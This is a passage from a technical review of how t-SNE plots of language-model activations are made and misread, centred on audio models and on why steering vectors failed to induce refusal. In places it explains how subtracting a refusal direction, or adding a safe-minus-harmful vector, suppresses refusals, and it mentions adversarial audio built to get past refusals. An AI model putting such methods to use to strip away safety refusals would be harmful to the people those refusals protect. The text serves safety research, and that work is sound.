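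These perplexities are at or below the bottom of the usual range, so the examples probably overstate the danger at the default of 30. But a similar problem could arise with activations that change gradually, for instance with the length of the question. A plot might split the typed questions into several clumps, and a researcher could easily invent an explanation for each.

Haridas and Murray also offer a partial explanation for why so many different results are possible. For smooth, perfectly round distributions of data, they construct infinitely many stationary maps that differ by more than a rotation or reflection. The argument depends on two unproved conjectures, and some of these maps may be unstable, so a program would rarely stop at them. Still, the argument suggests that the variety of results comes from the loss itself, and that a better optimiser wouldn't remove it.

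False clusters are less of a worry when the plot is coloured by labels that t-SNE never received, such as modality. t-SNE can split continuous data at arbitrary places, but those splits are unlikely to match the labels. If nearly all the typed questions fall in one cluster and nearly all the spoken ones in another, the plot is good evidence that modality affects which activations are neighbours. Clusters within one colour lack this evidence, so they could still be artefacts of t-SNE.

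### Clusters that go missing

A t-SNE plot can hide a modality gap that is easy to detect along a single direction. If the means in the 4,096-dimensional example were 4 apart instead of 16, the shift would add only 16 to the squared distance, and a typical spoken question would get $e^{-0.16}$, or 85%, of the affinity of a typical typed one. t-SNE would mix the two colours, but a boundary halfway between the true means would still sort about 98% of the questions correctly.

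In that case the affinities hardly contain the groups, but t-SNE can also lose groups that the affinities do contain. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, give five real examples, including sensor readings from a space shuttle and measurements of single cells. When they sorted each affinity table by cluster, most of the high affinities were within clusters and formed clear blocks. But the t-SNE plots looked like a ball, a tangle or a diamond full of tiny fragments.

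On the three smallest datasets, perplexities from 10 to 150 failed to show the clusters. Two other optimisers often found maps with a lower loss, but these didn't show the clusters either. Stochastic Cluster Embedding, another method, did show them, and its maps had a higher t-SNE loss. The failure therefore came from the loss that t-SNE minimises. The straight-line example supports this, since the map from a random start had a slightly lower loss than the one from a PCA start but preserved the line less well.

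Yang and colleagues also tested whether real data meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee t-SNE shows clusters. The theorem of Linderman and Steinerberger requires a minimum affinity between any two points in the same cluster. In a standard dataset of handwritten digits, 48% of such pairs fell below that minimum. In an artificial dataset of two visibly separate crescents, 92% did, because points at opposite ends of a crescent have almost no affinity. None of the seven datasets that Yang and colleagues checked had the separation that Arora and colleagues assume. t-SNE still often works well on such data.

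The five failures involve between 58,000 and 11 million points. At a perplexity of 30, each point's effective neighbours are a tiny fraction of its cluster, so the cluster is likely to split into fragments. With 200 questions per modality, the same perplexity covers about 15% of a modality's points. This kind of failure should therefore be less common in modality plots, though no one appears to have measured how common it is.

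van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, provide a way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. They compute the share of each point's affinity that goes to points with its own label, and call this precision. In the example with 4,096 dimensions, it is about 93% when the means are 16 apart and 54% when they are 4 apart, where 50% would mean no separation. If precision is low, no arrangement on the page can be expected to recover the groups. If it is high and the plot still shows no clusters, the layout may be to blame. They add a second measure, recall, the share of the points with the same label to which a point has any connection, because a cluster can also fall apart into pure fragments.

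### What no map can preserve

Li and Mossel (2026) also studied data with too much structure to fit in two dimensions. When more than three points are all equally far apart, t-SNE collapses them onto a single spot at any perplexity, the same collapse they proved for extreme perplexities. This also happens approximately with random points on a sphere in very many dimensions. If all the kernel widths are equal and the number of points is enormous, the best map puts nearly all of them in a tiny ball.

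This seems to contradict the proofs that t-SNE separates clusters in high dimensions. Li and Mossel examine a case where both results should apply, a sphere split into two caps by removing a thin band around its equator. They suggest three explanations. The best map may be a tiny ball that still shows two groups when enlarged. Early exaggeration may separate the caps before later steps mix them again. Or the program may stop at a local minimum that represents the data better than the global minimum does. Their experiments mainly support the first explanation, although they couldn't use nearly as many dimensions as the theory assumes.

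Even when the two groups are visible, the positions of points within them may mean little. Li and Mossel prove that for random points on a high-dimensional sphere, any map to the plane puts almost every point right next to one that was far from it in the data. This limit applies to PCA and UMAP as well as t-SNE. A reader who looks for what two neighbouring questions in the speech cluster have in common may be interpreting an artifact of the layout.

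### How to read size, density and distance

The area of a cluster in a t-SNE plot doesn't show how widely the activations scatter. Suppose the speech and text groups are so far apart that they have almost no affinity for each other. If all the distances within the speech group are multiplied by ten and the groups stay well apart, the kernel widths in the speech group also grow tenfold, so its affinities and the plot stay the same. A cluster's area depends more on how many points it contains, since all points repel one another. Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *DRtool*, also warn that the sizes and locations of clusters can be unreliable.

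**Density.** The same adjustment evens out differences in density, so a crowded region and a sparse one can look alike. Biologists developed a variant of t-SNE, called den-SNE, to show these differences.

The white space between two clusters shows that few points have close neighbours on the other side, but its width is a poor measure of the gap in the data. If the plotted gap between two modalities is twice as wide at layer 20 as at layer 10, that is not evidence that the modality gap in the activations has doubled, or even grown.

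t-SNE is designed to keep each activation's nearest neighbours close to it in the plot, and adding a constant to all the squared distances doesn't change which points are nearest. Clean separation by colour therefore suggests that a typed question's nearest neighbours are mostly other typed questions, but it doesn't show whether they are 1% or 50% nearer than the other inputs.

### The case for t-SNE

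The insensitivity to a constant can be an advantage. In the 4,096-dimensional example, the 8,192 comes entirely from noise, and ignoring it makes a real difference visible. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work suggesting that the property helps to filter out high-dimensional noise. It may therefore help someone find out whether two groups differ, but it is a problem for judging how large the difference is, because the difference should be compared with the discarded constant.

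t-SNE is also good at finding clusters that nobody has labelled. Li and Mossel show an example with ten equally spaced clusters of 100 points each in ten dimensions. t-SNE separates them, but a PCA plot can't, because the differences between the clusters extend over nine directions and PCA draws only two. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, cite a comparison by Xia and colleagues which found t-SNE and UMAP the most suitable methods for identifying clusters and PCA unsuitable.

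This advantage matters less when a researcher already knows the two groups. In the example with means 16 apart, the variance along the line between the means is 65, against 1 in every other direction. The first principal component would lie along that line, so a PCA plot would show both groups. The plot could miss them if something else, such as the topic of the question, caused more variance in at least two other directions.

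### How often people misread the plots

Cashman and colleagues examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that contained plots of this general kind. Authors compared several clusters in 46 papers (65%) and gave a meaning to regions or axes of the plot in 34 (48%). Some treated the four quadrants as four clusters, and others interpreted the distances between clusters in plots that don't preserve them. Many papers also left out settings such as the perplexity, so readers can't rule out that the authors chose the most attractive plot.

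The review calls misinterpretation common but doesn't count how many papers were wrong. The 65% is not an error rate, since most of the papers used PCA, which allows some conclusions about distances and axes. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a review of 136 papers and interviews that misuse has become increasingly common, and its main example is comparing distances between clusters.

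Cashman and colleagues also describe a frequent pattern that closely resembles the modality plots. Researchers colour the points by groups they already expect to differ, then take visible separation as confirmation that the groups can be distinguished in the data. This uses the plot as an informal statistical test with no error rate. The review excluded computer science, so it doesn't show how often researchers make this mistake with language model activations.

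## How is a layer-by-layer plot made, and which choices change it?

Before running t-SNE, a researcher decides which inputs to compare, which vector to save for each input, and which vectors to put in the same map. Each decision can create or remove a cluster.

### The recipe

The first step is to assemble matched inputs. Lin and colleagues took harmful questions from existing safety tests, paired them with harmless ones written by a language model, and used an OpenAI text-to-speech system to read both aloud. With the typed versions, this gives four groups: typed harmful, typed harmless, spoken harmful and spoken harmless.

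The researcher then runs the model once on each input and saves the last-token activation at the chosen layers. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) used layers 0, 8, 16, 24 and the last in Qwen2-Audio and two other audio models, along with the audio encoder's output. Saving five layers for 400 inputs to Qwen2-Audio gives five tables, each with 400 rows and 4,096 columns. The researcher runs t-SNE on each table separately and marks the resulting points, for example with one colour per modality and a different shape for harmful questions.

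Each layer produces several vectors that could be saved. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, recorded six per layer in GPT-2 and LLaMA: the results of the two rescaling steps, the outputs of attention and of the matrix multiplications that follow it, and the running total after each of these outputs is added. In the middle layers, the attention outputs and the outputs of the matrix multiplications occupied separate regions of the plot. Plotting both kinds together would therefore produce clusters that have nothing to do with the input.

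Layer-by-layer plots normally use the running total at the end of each layer. These models rescale the total once more after the last layer, before they predict a word, so two papers that both plot the "final layer" may be plotting different vectors. Ning and colleagues found that the average length of the vectors jumped in the last layer and fell again after this rescaling.

### Last token or average?

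Some researchers average the activations over all positions instead of saving the last one. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *SEAM*, do this for problems that exist both in written notation and as pictures, such as chess positions. For an input with $s$ positions, they plot

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{j=1}^{s} h_j$$

Their reason is that a single special token may not capture all the modality-specific information in the middle layers, while an average covers the whole image or text. Averaging makes sense for studying how the model represents the input, but the last token is better for studying why it gave a certain answer, since the model predicts the answer's first word from that token.

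An average over token positions includes the image or audio positions themselves, whereas information about modality can reach the last token only through attention. Averages should therefore cluster by modality more easily, but a plot of them can't show how much of the difference reaches the last token.

Averages are sensitive to length, too. Suppose every prompt contains 20 tokens of formatting and instructions, plus either 10 tokens for a typed question or 100 vectors for a spoken one. Let $a$ be the mean activation over the shared tokens and $q$ the mean over the question, and suppose that both are exactly the same in the two modalities. Then the averages are

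$$\bar{h}_{\text{typed}} = \frac{20a + 10q}{30} = \tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}q, \qquad \bar{h}_{\text{spoken}} = \frac{20a + 100q}{120} = \tfrac{1}{6}a + \tfrac{5}{6}q$$

They differ by $(a - q)/2$, so t-SNE could draw two clusters even though the model treats the parts of the input identically. Tang and colleagues use text inputs that contain only the notation, without instructions, which should limit this effect.

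A third option is to plot every token as its own point. *VL-InterpreT* (Aflalo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) does this for words and image patches, after removing stop words and background patches. Such a plot can show whether the word "plants" lies near the patches that contain plants. But hundreds of points may come from a single input, so a dense cluster is weak evidence of how other inputs behave.

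### One map or several?

Aflalo and colleagues run t-SNE separately for each layer, starting with the vectors that enter the first layer, so the maps have no common axes. Rotating or mirroring a t-SNE map doesn't change its loss, and different starting positions can rearrange the clusters. If the spoken questions are at the top left at layer 8 and at the bottom right at layer 16, that is not evidence that their activations have changed. Readers can still track which questions stay in a cluster together from map to map.

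Putting all the layers into one t-SNE run would give them common axes, but the differences between layers would probably dominate the map. When Ning and colleagues plotted all layers together with PCA, the longer vectors of the later layers dominated the plot. It became informative only after they scaled every vector to length one, and it then mainly showed a progression from layer to layer. With PCA, a researcher can also fit the axes on one set of activations and project other sets onto them.

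Different modalities have to share a map, because two separate maps can't show whether typed and spoken questions overlap. *Model Distribution-Aware Multimodal Dataset Distillation* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) plots the outputs of image and text encoders on one map, with circles for images and triangles for texts. The map also depends on which groups are included in the run. Peng and colleagues include harmless, harmful and adversarial requests (harmful ones reworded to get past refusals) in both modalities, which makes six groups. t-SNE gives each point a fixed total affinity, divided among the other points, so removing the adversarial requests could change how the other four groups are arranged.

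### Sample size, perplexity and seed

Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 30 and 1,000 steps, but not the seed or the number of points. Where they present their plots, neither Lin and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report any of these four details, and Peng and colleagues also don't specify the token position.

The number of points affects what a given perplexity means. The dataset Lin and colleagues name in their plot has 350 pairs of harmful and harmless questions, 100 for building their defence and 250 for testing it. At a perplexity of 30, a point's effective neighbours would make up about 30% of a group of 100, but only 12% of a group of 250. Perplexity can even force very small groups together. A point in a group of 20 can't have 30 effective neighbours within that group, so some of its affinity must go to points in other groups, however far away they are.

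Most papers that omit such settings used the defaults, according to Cashman and colleagues, so a reader who knows the library and its version can often guess the perplexity. The number of points and the seed are harder to guess.

Repeating the run with different seeds shows how much the seed matters. Ning and colleagues did this with UMAP after a reviewer asked about stability. Attention outputs were separated from the other outputs every time. But in three of the six LLaMA maps they show, a few stray points squeezed the main cloud into a smaller area, in one case severely. A reader who saw only one of these maps couldn't tell which features would reappear in another run.

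### A check before the first layer

Chat prompts usually end in the same formatting token, so all 400 last-token vectors should be identical before the first layer. Checking this is a simple way to test whether the extraction worked.

This holds for models that don't add a position vector. LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside attention and leaves the token vectors alone. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position, so its starting vector is

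$$h^0_{\text{last}} = E[\text{last token}] + P[\text{position}]$$

where $E$ is the token table and $P$ the table of position vectors. GPT-2's position vectors lie along a kind of helix. If a typed prompt ended at position 30 and a spoken one at position 120, the two would start at different places on this curve, and a plot could separate them by length alone.

A researcher can do this check without t-SNE by counting the distinct vectors. A LLaMA-type model should have one for each different final token, and a GPT-2-type model should have one for each combination of final token and position. If all the vectors are identical, there are no differences for t-SNE to plot, so any scatter is left over from the starting layout.

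If the typed and spoken questions form clusters at this stage in a LLaMA-type model, they must end in different tokens. The researcher may have applied the chat template only to the typed questions. Padding could also be the cause. Programs often process several prompts together and pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If these come at the end, code that takes the last position saves the activation at a dummy token for every prompt except the longest. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by using the last *valid* position.

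"Layer 0" may mean the vectors before the first layer, but Ning and colleagues count layers from zero, so their "block 0" is the first layer itself. After that layer, attention has already brought information from the rest of the prompt into the last token's vector, so clusters by modality can be real.

In the early layers, the vector of the shared formatting token can make up most of the activation, leaving only small differences between inputs. t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the distances, so the map for layer 1 can look as widely spread as the one for layer 20. Reporting the average distance between activations as a fraction of their average length would show how much the relative spread differs between layers.

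### What changes along with the modality

Even when the questions use the same words, other differences between the prompts can affect the last token's activations through attention and produce a cluster that looks like an effect of modality.

**Instructions.** Lin and colleagues pair each recording with the typed sentence "Please generate detailed steps for the question in the audio." In the section with their plot, they don't say which instruction came with the typed questions. If the typed questions had a different instruction or none, the last-token activations could reflect that difference even if the model represented speech and text in the same way. Typed and spoken questions can also go in different parts of the prompt. In the text tests of Peng and colleagues, one model, Freeze-Omni, accepted typed text only in its system prompt, which is normally reserved for the developer's instructions,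 so typed and spoken requests also had different roles in the conversation.

Differences in input length could separate speech from text in the plot. A spoken question takes up about ten times as many positions as a typed one. Ning and colleagues averaged LLaMA's middle-layer activations at each position over 64 book passages and found that the early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. The last token of a short typed prompt could therefore fall in the tail, and the last token of a longer spoken prompt in the cloud. They couldn't determine whether position encoding or the growing amount of earlier text causes the pattern, but either could separate the modalities.

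Length can also differ between harmful and harmless questions. Peng and colleagues illustrate their harmless rewrites by turning a nine-word request for a bomb tutorial into a fifteen-word request about a papier-mâché volcano. One of the attacks in their additional plots puts worked examples before the request, which makes the difference in length much larger. With three examples, the recordings average 330 seconds, while the plain requests average 12 words.

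In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) built fixed token vectors from pictures of the tokens' characters, all resized to the same square. Longer tokens gave denser pictures, and the t-SNE clusters corresponded to the number of characters, not to meaning. These were input vectors rather than last-token activations, but they show how a surface property can dominate a t-SNE plot.

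**Voice and recording batch.** If the harmful questions come from one source and the harmless ones from another, the plot may separate them by source. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares harmful requests in a synthetic voice with harmless questions from natural speech. In the vectors of WavLM, an encoder that captures the acoustics, the harmful requests formed a tight cluster, which the paper attributes to traces of the speech synthesis. In the vectors of Whisper, harmful and harmless recordings were thoroughly mixed. Models built on Whisper may be less prone to this problem, though a mixed t-SNE plot doesn't rule out a difference. Recordings from two sessions could also separate if the microphone or background noise changed in between. Lin and colleagues use the same synthesiser for harmful and harmless speech, which avoids the problem when comparing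 the two.

*Jailbreak-AudioBench* gives more direct evidence that the sound itself can create clusters. It plots the same harmful requests with different audio edits. In Qwen2-Audio, the points grouped by type of edit in the early layers, then merged with those for the unedited recordings by the final layers. A plot of an early layer may therefore reflect the recording more than the request.

Peng and colleagues conclude that the voice has little influence on whether harmful requests succeed, since the average success rate over 12 models stays between 21.5% and 24.5% across genders, accents, synthesisers and human speakers. But the rate changed much more in some individual models. Qwen2-Audio's rose from 7.3% with the default voice to 15.4% with either a male or a female one, and SALMONN's fell from 38.6% to 19.1% with a British accent. These differences are in behaviour, not activations,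 but they make it risky to assume that one synthetic voice can represent speech in general.

Some audio models don't run without a recording, so Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to the typed requests for six of them, including LLaMA-Omni. They don't say whether they also did this for their t-SNE plots. If they did, every typed request to LLaMA-Omni contained the same block of audio vectors, while those to Qwen2-Audio, which doesn't need the silence, contained none. The silence could make the typed requests more alike, or bring them closer to the spoken ones, which also contain audio. A difference between the two models' plots could then come from the silence rather than the architecture.

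Ruling out these alternatives takes control experiments, such as typed prompts padded to the length of the spoken ones.

### When a few coordinates decide the distances

t-SNE computes distances from all 4,096 coordinates, but they need not count equally. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found a handful of coordinates 10 to 100 times larger than the median in every language model it examined.

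Unusually large activations come in two kinds, massive activations and outlier features, and usually only outlier features matter for the last token. Massive activations are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, but they occur at a single position and hardly change between inputs, according to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026). In LLaMA and GPT-2, Ning and colleagues found the extreme vectors at the first position. Outlier features are coordinates that are large at many positions, so they can affect the last token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) counted 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B version, and none coincided with the coordinates of the massive activations. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input.

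A coordinate affects the distances only if it varies between inputs. If it is large but constant, it cancels when one activation is subtracted from another. Suppose 4,095 coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one more has a standard deviation of 64. That one coordinate contributes $64^2 = 4{,}096$ to the total variance, about as much as all the others together. If it responds to punctuation or prompt length, the map will largely show punctuation or prompt length. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that such coordinates in older models were particularly sensitive to full stops and to the first position.

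How serious this is depends on the model. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with very large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them needed hundreds. Many audio models build on Qwen language models, so it makes sense to check the spread of each coordinate before plotting.

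Scaling every activation to length one, or using cosine distance (which compares only directions), removes differences in length, but a dominant coordinate still dominates because scaling a vector leaves the proportions between its coordinates unchanged. A more direct test is to hold the suspicious coordinates at their average value and run t-SNE again. *Attention Mean Fields* does this for its own measurements and describes the result as a modest correction. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation also works, but it gives noise-only coordinates the same weight as informative ones.

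Single outlying points cause a different problem. Ning and colleagues often left out the first position because a few very long vectors can hide the structure among the others in PCA, and in UMAP with ordinary distances. Their repeated UMAP runs also produced stray points, but vector length couldn't have caused these because the runs used cosine distance. Ning and colleagues also ruled out vectors of almost zero length, whose direction would be arbitrary. t-SNE keeps outliers close to the other points, but one extreme activation can still distort a PCA initialization. The first component may then mostly separate that activation from the rest, leaving the others bunched together along that axis.

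Averaging over all positions, unlike using only the last token, includes the first token's massive activation. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 at the first position and near zero elsewhere. The average is about 33 for a prompt of 30 tokens and 8 for one of 120, so short typed prompts and long spoken ones would differ by about 25 on this coordinate even if the model processed them the same way. Leaving the first position out of the average avoids this. The final-layer plots of Tang and colleagues should be less affected, since Ning and colleagues found that these extreme vectors shrink towards the end of the network.

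## What do the plots show for text and speech, and does the picture explain why steering fails?

SARSteer is a method for making audio models refuse harmful spoken requests. In the paper that introduced it, Lin and colleagues use a t-SNE plot to explain why two simpler methods failed. Both methods add a steering vector computed from recordings, and both made Qwen2-Audio answer harmful questions more often. Lin and colleagues conclude that harmful and harmless speech lie too far apart inside the model for steering to work.

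### The plot of Qwen2-Audio

The plot shows last-token activations for harmful and harmless questions, both typed and spoken, with one panel for shallow layers and one for intermediate layers. The typed harmful and harmless questions overlap in the shallow panel and separate in the intermediate one, while the spoken ones are separate in both. Lin and colleagues infer that typed questions share a region through which steering can move activations from one group to the other. Speech has no such region, so in their view speech activations "cannot serve as a feasible operating space for safety steering".

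The paper describes the separation in speech as present at all layers, but the two panels show only two of the 32, which is weak evidence for that claim. The text doesn't give a layer number for either panel.

They also say that the typed questions become linearly separable at the intermediate depth, so a flat boundary can divide the harmful from the harmless. A t-SNE plot can't show this, because the method doesn't preserve flat boundaries. Separability is also almost guaranteed here, because the dataset has only 700 questions per modality. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, even random ones, unless some points line up exactly. A more useful test is to fit a boundary to some of the questions and check whether it also sorts the rest.

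Lin and colleagues suggest that spoken questions separate so early because the audio encoder has already processed the recording heavily before the language model receives it, whereas typed words arrive unprocessed. This is plausible, since the encoder may pass on much of the content. But the early clusters could also reflect the length or wording of the harmless rewrites, and the plot can't be used to distinguish these from harmfulness.

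### What happened with three steering vectors

The two simpler methods use differences between mean last-token activations, computed separately at each layer from 100 pairs of spoken questions:

$$v_{\text{safe}-\text{harmful}} = \mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}, \qquad v_{\text{refused}-\text{complied}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{complied}}$$

The safe-minus-harmful vector compares the two halves of each pair. The refused-minus-complied vector compares the harmful questions the model refused with those it answered. During the test, the program adds 0.1 times the vector to the activation at every token the model generates.

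SARSteer computes its vector from harmful spoken questions too, but compares each with a copy of itself. The copy has the same recording, with a refusal such as "I cannot assist with that." added to the typed instruction:

$$v_{\text{refusal text}} = \mu_{\text{harmful + refusal text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

The method then runs PCA on the activations for the 100 harmless questions and removes the top ten directions from the vector, so that steering interferes less with harmless requests.

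Lin and colleagues tested the vectors on 250 other harmful spoken questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that a separate language model judged harmful. Kimi-Audio and Voxtral-Mini are audio models from other developers, and Qwen2-Audio-Base is Qwen2-Audio before instruction training.

| Model | No steering | Safe minus harmful | Refused minus complied | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
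| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 10.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 5.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Base | 62.8 | 45.6 | 46.4 | 15.2 |

Qwen2-Audio gives mostly similar results on other questions. On a spoken version of SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of unsafe request, the rate rose from 27.5% to 75.5% and 78.4% with the two speech-derived vectors. But on AJailBench, a set of recordings altered to get past refusals, the safe-minus-harmful vector lowered the rate from 48.8% to 38.5%.

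The percentages are probably somewhat too high. People checked 500 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had flagged 43 safe answers as unsafe and missed 3 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then gave related but harmless material. This error should be rarest when the model seldom refuses, so it is unlikely to have caused the large increases.

Lin and colleagues describe the speech-derived vectors as noisy perturbations that fail to induce refusal. But noise should damage the model's answers in general, and performance on ordinary audio tasks hardly dropped. On AirBench, a test scored from 1 to 10, Qwen2-Audio averaged 7.43 without steering and 7.32 and 7.44 with the two vectors. Steering seems to have specifically reduced refusal. A random vector of the same length would have been a useful control, but they don't report one.

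### The safe-minus-harmful vector points away from refusal

The paper doesn't consider a simpler explanation for the increase, which is that its safe-minus-harmful vector is the refusal direction with the sign reversed. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) defines the refusal direction as the harmful mean minus the harmless mean, and reports that adding it induces refusal. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) adds this kind of vector in text models to make them refuse harmless requests, and subtracts it to get past refusals of harmful ones. Adding the safe-minus-harmful vector amounts to doing that subtraction.

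The reversal also makes intuitive sense. The region of safe questions contains activations for questions that the model answers. If steering moves the activation for a request to fake a bank statement towards that region, the model may treat the request as an ordinary banking question and answer it.

The approximation that Lin and colleagues use to explain SARSteer gives the same result. They treat the model's tendency to refuse as a linear function of the activation, $s(h) \approx w \cdot h + b$. Adding $\alpha$ times the safe-minus-harmful vector changes this tendency by

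$$\Delta s \approx \alpha\, w \cdot (\mu_{\text{safe}} - \mu_{\text{harmful}}) = -\alpha\, w \cdot (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

The change is negative if the average harmful question tends to trigger refusal more than the average safe one. This is likely the case for Qwen2-Audio, which refused 62.0% of the harmful spoken questions and 21.6% of the safe ones by a keyword count. The calculation doesn't involve the distance between speech and text, and it would be the same for typed questions.

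The refusal rates in the newer models fit this account. Lin and colleagues report a balanced refusal rate, which combines the rates for harmful and safe questions:

$$\text{BRR} = \frac{1 + RR_{\text{harmful}} - RR_{\text{safe}}}{2}$$

They also give $RR_{\text{safe}}$ for these models, so we can calculate $RR_{\text{harmful}}$ from the formula. Steering with the safe-minus-harmful vector lowered the refusal rate for harmful questions from 43.6% to 1.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni, from 91.6% to 31.2% in Qwen3-Omni and from 43.2% to 30.8% in Voxtral-Mini. The refusal rate for safe questions was at most 1% before steering and zero afterward in all three models.

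Qwen2-Audio-Base is the only model in the table for which both speech-derived vectors lowered the rate of harmful answers. Without steering, its balanced refusal rate was 48.6%, which means it refused safe questions at least as often as harmful ones. There was thus little reason to expect the difference between harmful and safe activations to match refusal. The balanced refusal rate stayed near 50% with either vector, so harmful answers may have dropped because the model refused all questions more often or because its answers got worse.

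*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) found that removing a single direction lowers the refusal margin, the model's initial preference for refusing over complying. But it is still only a prediction that the sign explains the result in Qwen2-Audio. If it does, adding the harmful-minus-safe vector to spoken questions should increase refusals, and adding the safe-minus-harmful vector to typed questions in the same model should reduce them, as it does for speech. Lin and colleagues report neither experiment, and their one test on a text-only model, Qwen2, covers only SARSteer.

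### The refused-minus-complied vector is harder to explain

The reversed sign can't explain why the refused-minus-complied vector failed. This vector points from questions the model answered towards questions it refused, so adding the vector should increase refusals. Yet harmful answers rose to 90.8% in Qwen2-Audio, the highest figure in the table.

The t-SNE plot doesn't help here because it labels questions only as harmful or safe. This vector compares harmful questions the model refused with harmful questions it answered, and both groups share one label. The plot would have to mark them separately to show how they lie relative to each other.

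The refused and answered questions may differ in more than the model's response, because they aren't similarly worded pairs like those used for the safe-minus-harmful vector. If the model mostly refuses questions about weapons and mostly answers questions about fraud, the vector from the answered group to the refused group will partly point from fraud to weapons. One group can also be very small. At Qwen3-Omni's refusal rate, only about eight of the 100 harmful questions would have received an answer, so the mean for that group would depend heavily on those few.

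Another possible cause is the strength of the intervention. Lin and colleagues multiply all three vectors by 0.1, but the vectors may have very different lengths, so they may change the activations by different amounts. They varied the factor only for SARSteer. A mismatch in position is a less likely cause. They compute the vectors at the end of the prompt and add them at the generated tokens, but they do the same for SARSteer, which works.

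In Voxtral-Mini, the refused-minus-complied vector lowered harmful answers from 34.0% to 26.8%, a larger drop than with SARSteer. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that speech activations offer no basis for steering. But the vector was designed to increase refusals, and refusals of harmful questions also fell, from 43.2% to 36.0%, as calculated from the formula for the balanced refusal rate. The model gave more answers that were neither recognisable refusals nor harmful.

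*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* computed the same kind of vector for 520 harmful spoken requests in two models built on a 28-layer language model. The activations moved sharply towards refusal in layers 20 to 26, counting from zero. In one of the models, Audio Flamingo 3, training on harmless audio weakened this signal. At layer 26, the average position along the refusal direction fell from about 186 to 34 after one training run and to 8 after another. The rate of harmful answers rose from 7.7% to 20.2% and 32.1%, respectively. Speech activations therefore contain a signal that tracks refusal, but detecting such a signal is easier than using it to steer a model.

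The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, the other model. It had answered only one of the 520 requests, so the "complied" mean is a single activation. The signal also matched behaviour less closely. It fell to about 37 after training on audio and about 42 after training on text, but the text-trained model, with the slightly stronger signal, gave more harmful answers (16.4% against 9.4%).

### Separate clusters do not block steering

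A steering vector can be added to any activation, so steering doesn't need the harmful and safe questions to overlap. The typed questions also form separate harmful and safe clusters at the intermediate depth, where Lin and colleagues expect steering to work for text. Steering even requires some separation, because the vector is the difference between the two groups' means and would be zero if they were equal.

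The steering is also too weak to move an activation from one cluster to the other in one step. With a factor of 0.1, it moves the activation a tenth of the distance between the means at any one layer. These changes can add up over successive layers, but the method doesn't require the activation to end up in the other cluster.

A gap between speech and text can't be the direct cause either. The two vectors that failed were both computed from and applied to spoken questions, so neither depended on text activations. The gap would be a more natural explanation if a vector computed from typed questions had failed on speech.

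SARSteer is evidence that speech activations can be steered. Its vector is called "text-derived" because the added refusal is typed, but both means used to compute it come from runs with a recording, and the model is processing speech when it is steered. The method changes which runs are compared, but the input is still speech. Harmful answers in Qwen2-Audio fell from 51.6% to 27.6% even when Lin and colleagues computed the vector only from safe spoken questions, with and without the refusal text. Leaving out the PCA step mostly increased refusals of safe questions, so that step isn't what makes the model refuse harmful ones.

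A more defensible version of the argument is that each harmful spoken question may differ from its safe partner in its own way, so the average difference fits few pairs. Separation in a t-SNE plot is not evidence of this, because two clusters can be far apart even when every pair differs by the same vector. The CKA scores that the paper gives as further support are more relevant.

### What the CKA scores measure

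Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of activations with paired rows. Here, row $i$ of $X$ could be a harmful question and row $i$ of $Y$ its safe partner. The score is high if questions that resemble each other in $X$ have partners that resemble each other in $Y$. In the linear form that Hsu and colleagues give,

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle HKH, HLH\rangle_F}{\|HKH\|_F\,\|HLH\|_F}, \qquad K = XX^\top, \quad L = YY^\top$$

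$K$ and $L$ each contain the dot products of every pair of rows within one set. The numerator multiplies $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and sums the results, and the denominator scales the score to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying $X$ by the matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ centres it by subtracting the mean of the $n$ rows from each row.

Lin and colleagues report a CKA of 0.063 between harmful and safe speech and 0.672 between harmful and safe text. With another kernel, which replaces the dot products with a bell curve of the distances, the scores are 0.143 and 0.680. They interpret the difference as confirmation of the large gap in the plot. But CKA can't detect a shift between the means of the two groups. Suppose every safe question differs from its harmful partner by the same vector $c$, however long:

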